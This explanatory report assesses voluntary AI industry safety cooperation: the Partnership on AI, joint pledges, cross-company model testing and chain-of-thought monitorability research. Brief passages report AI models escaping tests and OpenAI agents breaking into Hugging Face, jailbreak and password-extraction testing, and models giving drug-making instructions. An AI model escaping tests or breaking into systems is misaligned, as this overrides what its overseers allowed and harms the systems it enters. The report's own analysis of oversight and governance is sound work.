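The researchers wrote as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. This probably made it easier for staff of competing companies to sign the same recommendations, but it also meant that companies could ignore them without breaking a promise. Other researchers took up the subject. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed an inexpensive test of whether a reader can follow a model's reasoning and whether the text covers the steps needed to reach the answer. Anyone with a capable language model can run it.

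A year later, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reported that recent models had become better at solving problems without written reasoning, which could make monitoring less reliable. It also reported that developers could train models directly to be easier to monitor, though it is not yet clear how well the improvement survives further training. Keeping a model's reasoning readable might now take extra work, so a developer might care more about assurance that its rivals were doing it too.

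### Companies that tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results at the same time in August. Both companies turned off some of the models' external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025).

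OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models were good at keeping a password secret when a user tried to extract it, and they matched OpenAI's o3 with perfect scores on one such test. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of whether models invent facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided some errors but made them less useful.

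Anthropic found some problems but no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for instance, helped with misuse more readily than o3, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Each company therefore let a competitor publish unflattering findings about its products that it could have left out of its own system card.

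OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, since each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests for them. The companies risked few secrets, because OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public API and neither company had to reveal its weights or training methods. OpenAI had also released a newer model, GPT-5, by the time they published. Both companies had helped found the Frontier Model Forum two years earlier, and contacts made there may have helped, but the companies did not need a Forum rule to carry out the tests.

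In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had later discussed a more formal arrangement. Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language summary, *OpenAI and Anthropic in Talks to Stress-Test Each Other*, described the proposed agreement as legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and both promised not to keep the other's data.

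*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies dropped the deal after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan blames a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. The 2025 tests are evidence against such a general conclusion, because the same companies completed them voluntarily. But those tests were a single exercise, and a binding agreement would have made it harder for either company to stop when the results became inconvenient.

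The companies kept cooperating after the deal failed. In mid-September OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A coalition could still make mutual testing easier to organise. For the Forum's six members to all test each other, they would need fifteen contracts if each pair signed its own. A single agreement through the Forum could replace them, but all six companies would have to accept its terms.

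## The Partnership on AI's record and the charge of public relations

Critics accuse the companies in the Partnership on AI of ethics washing, or using ethical commitments or memberships to improve their reputations or avoid regulation without changing their conduct to match. The Partnership has existed since 2016 and publishes a good deal about its own work, so outsiders can test this accusation better than they could for a newer body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

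### What the accusation claims

The accusation usually combines the claims that companies joined to improve their reputations, that the Partnership has not changed what they do, and that it has helped them avoid regulation. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a company that joined for the publicity might later change a practice because its staff take the Partnership's advice seriously, while one with good intentions might change nothing because nobody with authority reads the advice.

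The claims also need different evidence. What executives said about their reasons, especially in private, would help show that companies joined for the sake of their reputations. One well-documented change that a member would not have made on its own would refute the claim that the Partnership changed nothing, though critics could still say that it changed nothing important. To show that the Partnership helped companies avoid regulation, a critic would need to name a rule that officials dropped, weakened or delayed, and show that the Partnership's work helped persuade them to do so.

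### The founding promise of open research

The founders were fairly frank about wanting to improve their reputation. On the day of the launch, Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that Amazon's representative, Ralf Herbrich, said the Partnership would help "to improve customer trust and benefit society". Parloff thought the companies were trying, at least in part, to defuse public fears about AI. Companies can seek trust by behaving better as well as by advertising, so these remarks do not show whether the members meant to change their behavior.

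In its founding announcement, the Partnership on AI promised that its members would publish openly licensed research on ethics, fairness, transparency, privacy, cooperation between people and AI, and the reliability of the technology. Its *Tenets* also commit members to open research on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications, and to a culture of openness among AI scientists and engineers.

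A company can keep the promise about open research and still hide how it trains its models, because the promise covers research about AI's effects, which has little commercial value to a rival. The commitment to a culture of openness is broader but sets no minimum standard. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote of "new models of open collaboration and accountability" in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), but the founders gave the Partnership no power to hold members to account.

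### Who pays and who belongs

According to the Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the founders promised companies and non-corporate members equal representation on the board, and six directors from non-profit organisations joined in 2017. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft initially provided most of the funding through multi-year grants. Member companies also pay dues. In 2025 the Partnership received 53% of its revenue from companies and 47% from philanthropy. If the companies stopped funding it, the Partnership would lose about half its budget, so they may have influence even without a board majority.

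Companies are a minority of the Partnership on AI's members. At the end of 2020, it had 98 partners: 52 non-profits, 26 academic institutions, 17 companies and three media organisations. By 2024, it had grown to 128 partners in 16 countries.

Some of the best-known campaign groups have left, however. VentureBeat (2020) named Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation as members, but none of the three is on the partner list in Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is still on it. The list includes no reasons for the absences, and a charity may leave because it lacks staff or in protest.

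### Ochigame's case that "ethical AI" served to avoid strict laws

Rodrigo Ochigame made the most detailed case against the Partnership in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept in 2019. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership. Joichi Ito, then the lab's director, led the group.

Ochigame argues that a government can leave a technology unregulated, require technical adjustments that barely reduce profits, or restrict or ban its use. Technology companies tend to support the first two options and oppose the third. In this view, talk of "ethical AI" helps them because it changes the question from whether anyone should use a product to how its makers can improve it. For example, making facial recognition more accurate does not address the objection that police should not use it at all.

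Ochigame's main example is a California measure, S.B. 10, that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms predicting whether a defendant was safe to release before trial. In November 2018, the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help write a statement to the state's Judicial Council, and told them there was "room to impact this legislation". The draft set minimum requirements for using the algorithms, such as checks for bias in the data. Ochigame and three colleagues objected because their research had led them to oppose these tools altogether, on the grounds that the tools learn from arrest and conviction records that reflect biased policing.

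The staff then added that many experts believed no one should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this a meek concession. Ito complained about the Partnership in a private message to a financier who had proposed a self-regulator for technology companies modelled on FINRA. "They water down stuff we try to say", he wrote. Ochigame and the others urged him to leave the Partnership, but the Media Lab stayed.

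The messages are good evidence that the Partnership tried to influence legislation, although its founders had said it did not intend to lobby. They are weaker evidence that it helped its corporate members avoid regulation. Ochigame acknowledges that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold these tools, so they had little direct interest in the result. California's voters rejected the measure in 2020. That year the Partnership took a firmer position against PATTERN, an algorithm that the US attorney general wanted officials to use to choose which federal prisoners to send home during the pandemic. An earlier version had put 30% of white men in the lowest risk group but only 7% of Black men.

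Facial recognition would be a better test, because Amazon, Microsoft and other Partnership founders worked on it. By the time Ochigame wrote, San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, had passed strict bans on it. The Partnership evidently did not prevent these bans, but four cities are weak evidence of what legislators elsewhere might have done without the industry's talk of ethics.

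Ochigame describes a meeting in January 2019 at which Ito and Suleyman discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Both claimed to have started with nobler intentions. In a message before the meeting, Ito recalled that Suleyman had wanted the Partnership to be "much more substantive". Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. If Ito's recollection is right, at least one founder wanted more than publicity from the Partnership and was also disappointed with it.

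### Access Now's resignation

The digital rights organisation Access Now joined the Partnership on AI about a year before leaving it, and hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms". When it joined, it said that ethical principles could only be a first step and that governments must add binding safeguards.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020, writing in its letter that civil society (charities, campaigners and other groups outside government and business) had an "increasingly smaller role" there. It "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or that the Partnership had encouraged them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership would never take the same position.

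Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years. She said companies had already made "incremental choices" because of it. Her examples included Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to build software that detects deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio). She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but would not name the organisations involved. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, based on where it could have the most effect.

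Lyons's examples were a weak answer, because a company can enter a contest without changing how it treats its users, and nobody can check a change at an unnamed company. But Access Now had seen only about a year of the Partnership's work, and only what a non-profit member could see. Its complaint also combined two problems, since the Partnership might have changed companies in modest ways and still been useless to an organisation that wanted a ban. The Partnership looked for agreement among its members, so it was never likely to call for a ban while Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology.

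Both companies suspended sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during the racial justice protests. Since the Partnership had taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology, public pressure is a more likely cause than its work.

### Baidu's departure

Baidu became the Partnership's first Chinese member in October 2018. Lyons called its admission an important step towards "a truly global partnership", according to CNN (2018). Knight (2020) reported in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* that Baidu left in 2020, citing the cost of membership and its weaker finances. Lyons said the company hoped to return in 2021, but it is not on the 2025 partner list.

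Cost alone is not a convincing explanation. The Partnership had projected revenue of $8.1 million. Even if its 23 corporate members had contributed all of it in equal shares, each would have paid about $350,000, or roughly 0.002% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, told Knight that China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined.

Baidu's exit suggests that the reputational benefit of membership is limited. If membership had greatly improved Baidu's standing in the United States or China, a company of its size would probably have kept paying for it. The exit provides little evidence about whether the Partnership changes how its members behave.

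### Who adopted the Partnership's advice

Since Access Now left, the Partnership has been able to point to named companies. The table lists its main outputs that could have changed what companies do or what the public knows about them.

| Output | Named adopters | Reported change | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on publishing risky research (2021) | Meta, for one model | Release of a training log, code and computing figures | Meta and the Partnership |
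| Advice on hiring data workers | DeepMind | New pay rule and review process | DeepMind and the Partnership |
| Synthetic media framework (2023) | 18 organisations | Public case studies | The organisations themselves |
| Guidance on deploying foundation models (2023) | None in the Partnership's own timeline | None attributed to a company | – |
| AI Incident Database (2020) | Open to anyone | A public record of AI failures | The Partnership |

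### The advice on publishing research

The Partnership's publication advice, which grew out of the debate over GPT-2, bears most directly on company secrecy. In its 2019 report on the model, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI said that it was working with the Partnership on ways to publish research responsibly, and that several partners, which it did not name, were already trying out processes based on the project.

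The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Researchers should disclose more in their papers, including the computing power they used, and discuss how people might use the work. Research managers should review the possible consequences of research early and praise staff who point out dangers. Conferences should consider in peer review how well authors have thought about the consequences, and set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish in full.

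The Partnership wrote that researchers should publish most work as widely as possible and that measures such as redaction or staged release belong in "rare cases". It also acknowledged that outsiders struggle to tell a company's real concern about harm from an effort to protect its intellectual property. As one remedy, it suggested that authors report any changes their employer made to a paper. This would have revealed some of the editing inside company laboratories, but not the papers that a company blocked completely.

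Meta followed the advice in May 2022, when it released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. *OPT* (2022) says the release followed the Partnership's recommendations and guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Meta published the code and a daily log of training, including breakdowns. It estimated that training caused 75 tons of carbon emissions, or roughly twice that with trial runs and idle time. Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that forbade commercial use.

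Some of what Meta published went well beyond the Partnership's advice, which covered computing figures but not a daily log. Meta also had its own reasons to be open. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) presented the release as part of the company's commitment to open science, and Meta had been publishing AI research for years. It might well have released most of the same material without the Partnership.

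However, some evidence connects the Partnership's 2021 advice to the OPT team's work. Y-Lan Boureau, a researcher at Facebook's AI laboratory, commented on the advice and later advised the team on responsible conduct. The Partnership's *Recommendations in Practice* quotes Susan Zhang, one of the lead researchers, as saying the team had been "fortunate" to have the recommendations. The team already wanted to publish, and the advice probably helped it decide what to include and how to limit access to the weights.

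The Partnership's advice to report computing power did not establish a lasting norm among its members. Miles Brundage of OpenAI had commented on the advice, yet less than two years later OpenAI left computing power out of its GPT-4 report. Among members in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM met every indicator on computing, but OpenAI, Google and Meta met few or none.

The Partnership had no means of ensuring that its members followed the recommendations in its 2021 paper. It stated that the paper did not represent the views of any particular member, so no company broke a promise by ignoring it. Some of the recommended changes had also been made before the paper appeared. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, reports that in 2020 NeurIPS had already required authors to discuss the wider effects of their work and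 had rejected four papers on ethical grounds. The survey also found less support for requiring researchers to share code, training data or trained models than for requiring some other kinds of disclosure, so secretive employers were not the only obstacle to openness.

### DeepMind's data workers

The Partnership's influence is clearest in the treatment of people whom AI companies pay to label data and judge models' answers. Many work for outside suppliers, often in poor conditions. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022) describes how DeepMind worked with the Partnership to adopt its advice on treating these workers better.

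DeepMind decided to use suppliers only in regions where workers would receive cash instead of gift cards or vouchers, according to Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*. It also changed its internal review of research that involves people. Reviewers now decide whether a project involves data workers or research participants, then check it against the new guidelines. Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps* reports that some researchers worried about the extra cost and time, but that DeepMind's managers went ahead.

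This is better evidence than a citation in a paper. DeepMind changed specific rules across the organisation, accepted some cost, and named the Partnership's advice as its starting point in its own account for an OECD catalogue of AI tools. Both organisations benefit from telling the story, and neither has published an independent check of how suppliers now pay workers. DeepMind might eventually have improved conditions without help. But the Partnership seems at least to have given it a ready set of rules, which makes it hard to defend the claim that the Partnership changed nothing.

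Agreement was possible because paying data workers better costs DeepMind some money but reveals no technical secrets to Google's rivals. DeepMind tightened its publication rules in the following years, while Google remained a member of the Partnership.

### Fake media, foundation models and incidents

The Partnership required supporters of its synthetic media framework to write case studies, which led companies to disclose information publicly. The first 16 case studies appeared in 2024, according to Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report*. Adobe, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok wrote some of them, and Google contributed one in 2025. These companies would probably not have written the case studies without the requirement.

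But each company chose its own example and described its own conduct. A case study may explain why a company labels AI-made images a certain way without showing that it would have labelled them differently had it not joined. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad called the framework "beneficial" but did not name a decision it had changed. The framework is also optional for partners. The case studies the Partnership published include none from Amazon, Apple or IBM, all counted as founding members.

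The Partnership also claims an indirect effect. *Progress Through Partnership*, its tenth-anniversary timeline, traces the idea for C2PA, the standard that records where a file came from, to conversations at the Partnership's 2019 members' meeting. This is plausible, since Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC all belonged to both the Partnership and the coalition behind the standard, but they had strong reasons of their own to want such a standard.

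There is less evidence that companies have used the Partnership's 2023 guidance on deploying foundation models (large models that other developers build products on). Its advice depends on a model's abilities and planned release, and it favours staged or restricted release at first for the most advanced models. The timeline lists Meta and DeepMind as users of earlier advice but no company that adopted this guidance. The Partnership later reviewed how developers document the effects of their models, and NIST cited that review. The citation is evidence that officials found the review useful. The review could eventually affect companies through official standards, but the citation is not evidence that any company has changed.

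The AI Incident Database informs the public about AI failures without needing companies' permission. The Partnership opened it in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports, collected from volunteers and managed by someone at XPRIZE, a non-profit partner. A product manager planning a translation service can search it and find the case of a man whom police reportedly arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Companies cannot keep an incident out of the database by staying silent if someone else learns of it. But the database does not require members to report failures that only they know about, which are the failures secrecy affects most.

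### How the Partnership plans to measure progress

In the Partnership's 2025 annual report, its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, wrote that "our collective impact is clear". The report lists 13 new partners, two new directors, a European committee, events in several countries, new reports and a contribution to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It could list much the same activities whether or not companies acted on the Partnership's advice. The contribution to the code is also relevant to the claim that the Partnership helps companies avoid regulation. It could have made the code stricter or weaker, and finding out would require comparing the Partnership's proposals with the final text.

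For its tenth anniversary, the Partnership announced two projects that could produce better evidence. Organisations will use a public Global AI Progress Hub to report what they are doing and what has come of it. A yearly Measures of Progress Report will assess whether those actions have had real results. A working group from inside and outside the Partnership will guide the report's methods.

The Hub's design has two weaknesses as a test of influence. Organisations will supply the information themselves, and those with the least to report can decline to take part. The Hub will also begin with the Partnership's own members, so its first editions will include few non-members to compare them with.

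The Partnership could reduce both problems by recording what each company did before it received advice, asking the same questions of similar companies that are not members, and naming those that decline to answer. The 2021 advice would be easy to start with, because anyone can check whether a company has published how much computing power it used to train its latest model.

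## Whether AI companies keep the promises they make together

The Partnership on AI mainly gives advice, which its members are free to ignore. In a joint pledge, companies announce what they will do, so outsiders can check whether they did it. Large AI companies have signed several pledges since 2023, usually at a government's request. But even when a company keeps a promise, the promise may not have changed what it did, because it may have promised only what it already planned to do.

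### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

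The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. The promise about research on risks to society, for instance, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers used only evidence that companies had published, such as research papers, model cards and blog posts. Two researchers each made all 480 decisions separately and agreed on 363 of them (76%). The whole team then discussed the rest.

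The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%).

| Commitment | Average | OpenAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made images and audio | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and risks | 64% | 71% | 14% |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% | 100% | 25% |
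| Test models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Protect model weights | 23% | 67% | 0% |

The highest average is inflated because companies that made no image or audio models had nothing to mark but still received full credit. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, which was higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight help run C2PA, whose shared standard for recording a file's origin may have made this promise easier to keep.

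Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's summary gives an average of 17%, but its detailed results give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has full marks in the detailed results but is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero. Either way, most companies published nothing that counted toward the score. Companies have good reason not to explain exactly how they guard their weights, because thieves could use the details. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have published something safely.

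Companies got some of their points for sharing information by belonging to certain groups. All sixteen got a point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Seven got another for a forum that shares information about risks, mostly because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. But the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement only in March 2025, after the period the study covers. They may have shared information informally before then, but the point is weak evidence that they did. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with a government, because both had agreed to let the Institute test their models.

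### Which signatories did better

Each of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than any of the ten other companies. The members averaged 74% and the others 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%.

These two comparisons overlap almost entirely, because the July signatories were the Forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, much like the later signatories. This is at most weak evidence that belonging to the Forum mattered more than signing early, because Inflection is a single company and Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

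The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, and Wang and colleagues note that it published technical reports partly for that purpose. Members outscored other companies by the equivalent of about ten indicators, which is too much to be explained by the few points that companies could earn through membership itself. But the Forum's members are among the largest AI developers, with more staff to run safety tests and write about them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' usual practices already fitted the pledge better, which would make the difference mostly a selection effect.

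Apple earned its four points for belonging to the government consortium, describing what its models can do, and advancing safety research and privacy. It was the only company that did not say which uses of its models were inappropriate. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before it. It also got no points for rewarding people who report flaws, although in October 2024 it had offered up to $1 million for security flaws in the servers that run its larger AI models. That reward may not satisfy a promise about AI systems, but the case shows how much a score can depend on researchers' interpretation of a vague pledge.

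### What a score based on public evidence leaves out

Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A zero on any of the others means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company that discloses little may do more than its score suggests. Apple is unusually secretive, so its score of 13% probably reflects its secrecy as well as its conduct. But an unreported safety test does little to help outsiders decide whether to trust a company's products.

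A company can also get credit for doing very little, because Wang and colleagues counted constructive steps even when the company did other things that worked against them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers were stricter about some of the companies' own claims. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public.

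The study cannot show what the pledge changed, because the researchers included actions from the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed, and did not estimate what each company would have done anyway. They recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to clarify its effect. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its promises with its actions. Readers can use it to see where evidence is missing, but not to learn which actions Anthropic would have taken without the pledge.

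### The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024 made a promise that is much easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework, its plan for managing severe risks, by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company had to state in its framework which risks it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level.

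Four companies later joined the original sixteen. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracked their policies in a public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By early 2025, it showed that twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Mistral AI, Inflection, Zhipu AI, Minimax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had not. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

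The list did not grow much afterwards. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had still not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). IBM scored far above its competitors in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but METR did not count IBM's summary as a framework for severe risks, so a high transparency score does not show that a company has published such a framework.

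Some companies published a document on time without doing everything they had promised. xAI released a draft for the summit and said it would revise it within three months, but took about six. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, judged that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the pledge.

The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out their frameworks. In 2025, British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge by publishing its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The pledge set no deadline or minimum content for model cards, so Google could defend a short, late one, and no one had been appointed to judge whether Google had broken it.

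All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published frameworks, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. This resembles the pattern for the White House pledge, and the explanation could again be that companies already more likely to keep such promises were the ones that joined the forum.

### What the frameworks commit companies to do

Publishing a framework means little if it leaves the company free to do as it likes. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

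These marks are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, while most of the frameworks were less than a year old. It is fairer to compare the frameworks with each other, but even then, companies could have promised much more. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

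The documents are especially weak where a company would have to give something up. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most wrote that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". An outsider would find it hard to prove that a company had broken such a promise.

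Several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. A company might reason that its model adds little danger if people can get the same help from a competitor's model. That can be true of one release, but if every company reasons this way, a single careless developer can lower the standard for all of them. A joint pledge should give each company some assurance that the others will be careful, but these frameworks let a company relax its precautions when it loses that assurance.

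Stelling and colleagues rated the text of the frameworks, not what companies did. A company may ignore a detailed framework or act cautiously despite a badly written one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their own rules. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had promised to hire outside reviewers to check.

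### The Munich accord on elections

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to work on ways to mark and detect such content, look for it on their platforms, and tell the public about their policies. In several cases they promised only to seek to do something, which makes a clear breach almost impossible.

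The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested four image generators with 40 requests each for misleading election pictures, such as a candidate ill in hospital. The tools complied in 41% of the 160 attempts. Midjourney, which had not signed the accord, complied 65% of the time, compared with about a third overall for the tools from three signatories, OpenAI, Microsoft and Stability AI. The group published these results less than three weeks after the signing, so they show where the companies started more than whether they kept their word. Midjourney's rules may also have been looser than the others' before the accord existed.

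A year after the signing, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, reviewed the signatories' reports, in which companies had again described their own conduct in their own terms. It credited them with some progress but criticised the accord for giving outsiders no way to verify the reports.

The 2024 elections did not bring the flood of convincing fakes that many people had feared. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from those elections and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. The accord's signatories can't take much credit for this. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that most of the deceptive examples could have been made cheaply without AI, so tighter controls on AI tools would have prevented little of the deception.

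### Voluntary pledges compared with other kinds of oversight

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares voluntary pledges with five other ways of overseeing powerful technology. The voluntary category covers the White House and Seoul pledges and the companies' own safety policies. Rost rates each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six requirements from political theory. The table gives his ratings for four of them.

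| Requirement | Voluntary pledges | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Act | US rules for AI in medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people bound by a decision get reasons they could accept | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability: someone can demand answers and impose consequences | Failing | Adequate | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility: an outside body can correct or stop the system | Strained | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
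| Non-domination: people affected can challenge decisions | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity: decisions are made at the lowest level that works | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: the arrangement survives if one part fails | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |

Voluntary pledges did worst of the six arrangements. Rost gives the example of Anthropic, which revised its safety policy in 2025 in ways that some observers thought weakened it. Nobody outside the company could object formally or impose a consequence. He acknowledges that AI companies have spent more on safety than any law required, and that some have delayed releases after their own tests.

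Rost's low rating follows partly from his definitions. For example, a private promise cannot have democratic approval, so it was bound to rate poorly on legitimacy. The accountability rating is more informative, because a pledge could include an independent checker and an agreed penalty. Even here Rost may be slightly too harsh, since outsiders have scored the companies by name and lawmakers have publicly asked Google to explain itself, though neither group could punish a company that ignored them.

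The British institute's rating for corrigibility also shows that an official tester with no legal powers has some of the same weaknesses as a pledge. The institute is a government body with expert staff, but it relies on companies to let it test their models and cannot stop a release.

All the ratings are Rost's own judgement, based on a framework he developed. He also accepts that he cannot separate the effects of weak rules from those of very capable technology in his six cases. Voluntary pledges have the weakest rules in his sample and cover the most capable AI models, so either could explain their poor result.

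### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of several companies signed a new pledge at the White House, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each reported that models had broken out of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* calls the pledge the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, and neither did Apple.

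The pledge has four points, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They also prevent it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
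- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The first two points depend on whether managers listen to their own staff. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An outside auditor and a board committee could help, because employees could take warnings to them instead of to the managers responsible for a launch. They would help less if those managers chose the auditor and decided what it could see.

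None of the four points requires a company to publish what the auditor finds. The auditor reports to the board, so under the pledge companies could disclose more to a selected outsider while the public learns nothing new. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges let the public verify whether companies keep them, but this one does not.

The White House announced no penalties for breaking the pledge. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that misleads consumers by breaking a public promise, but Duball points out that Trump left the commission out when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. The pledge leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

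*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the pledge a positive step that left some questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, however, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

The September document had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by then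 to review compliance.

The dates make the pledge easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023. If a company has not named an auditor by January, for instance, journalists can ask why. But they can check only that the auditor exists. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so it could meet the January deadline with very low ones.

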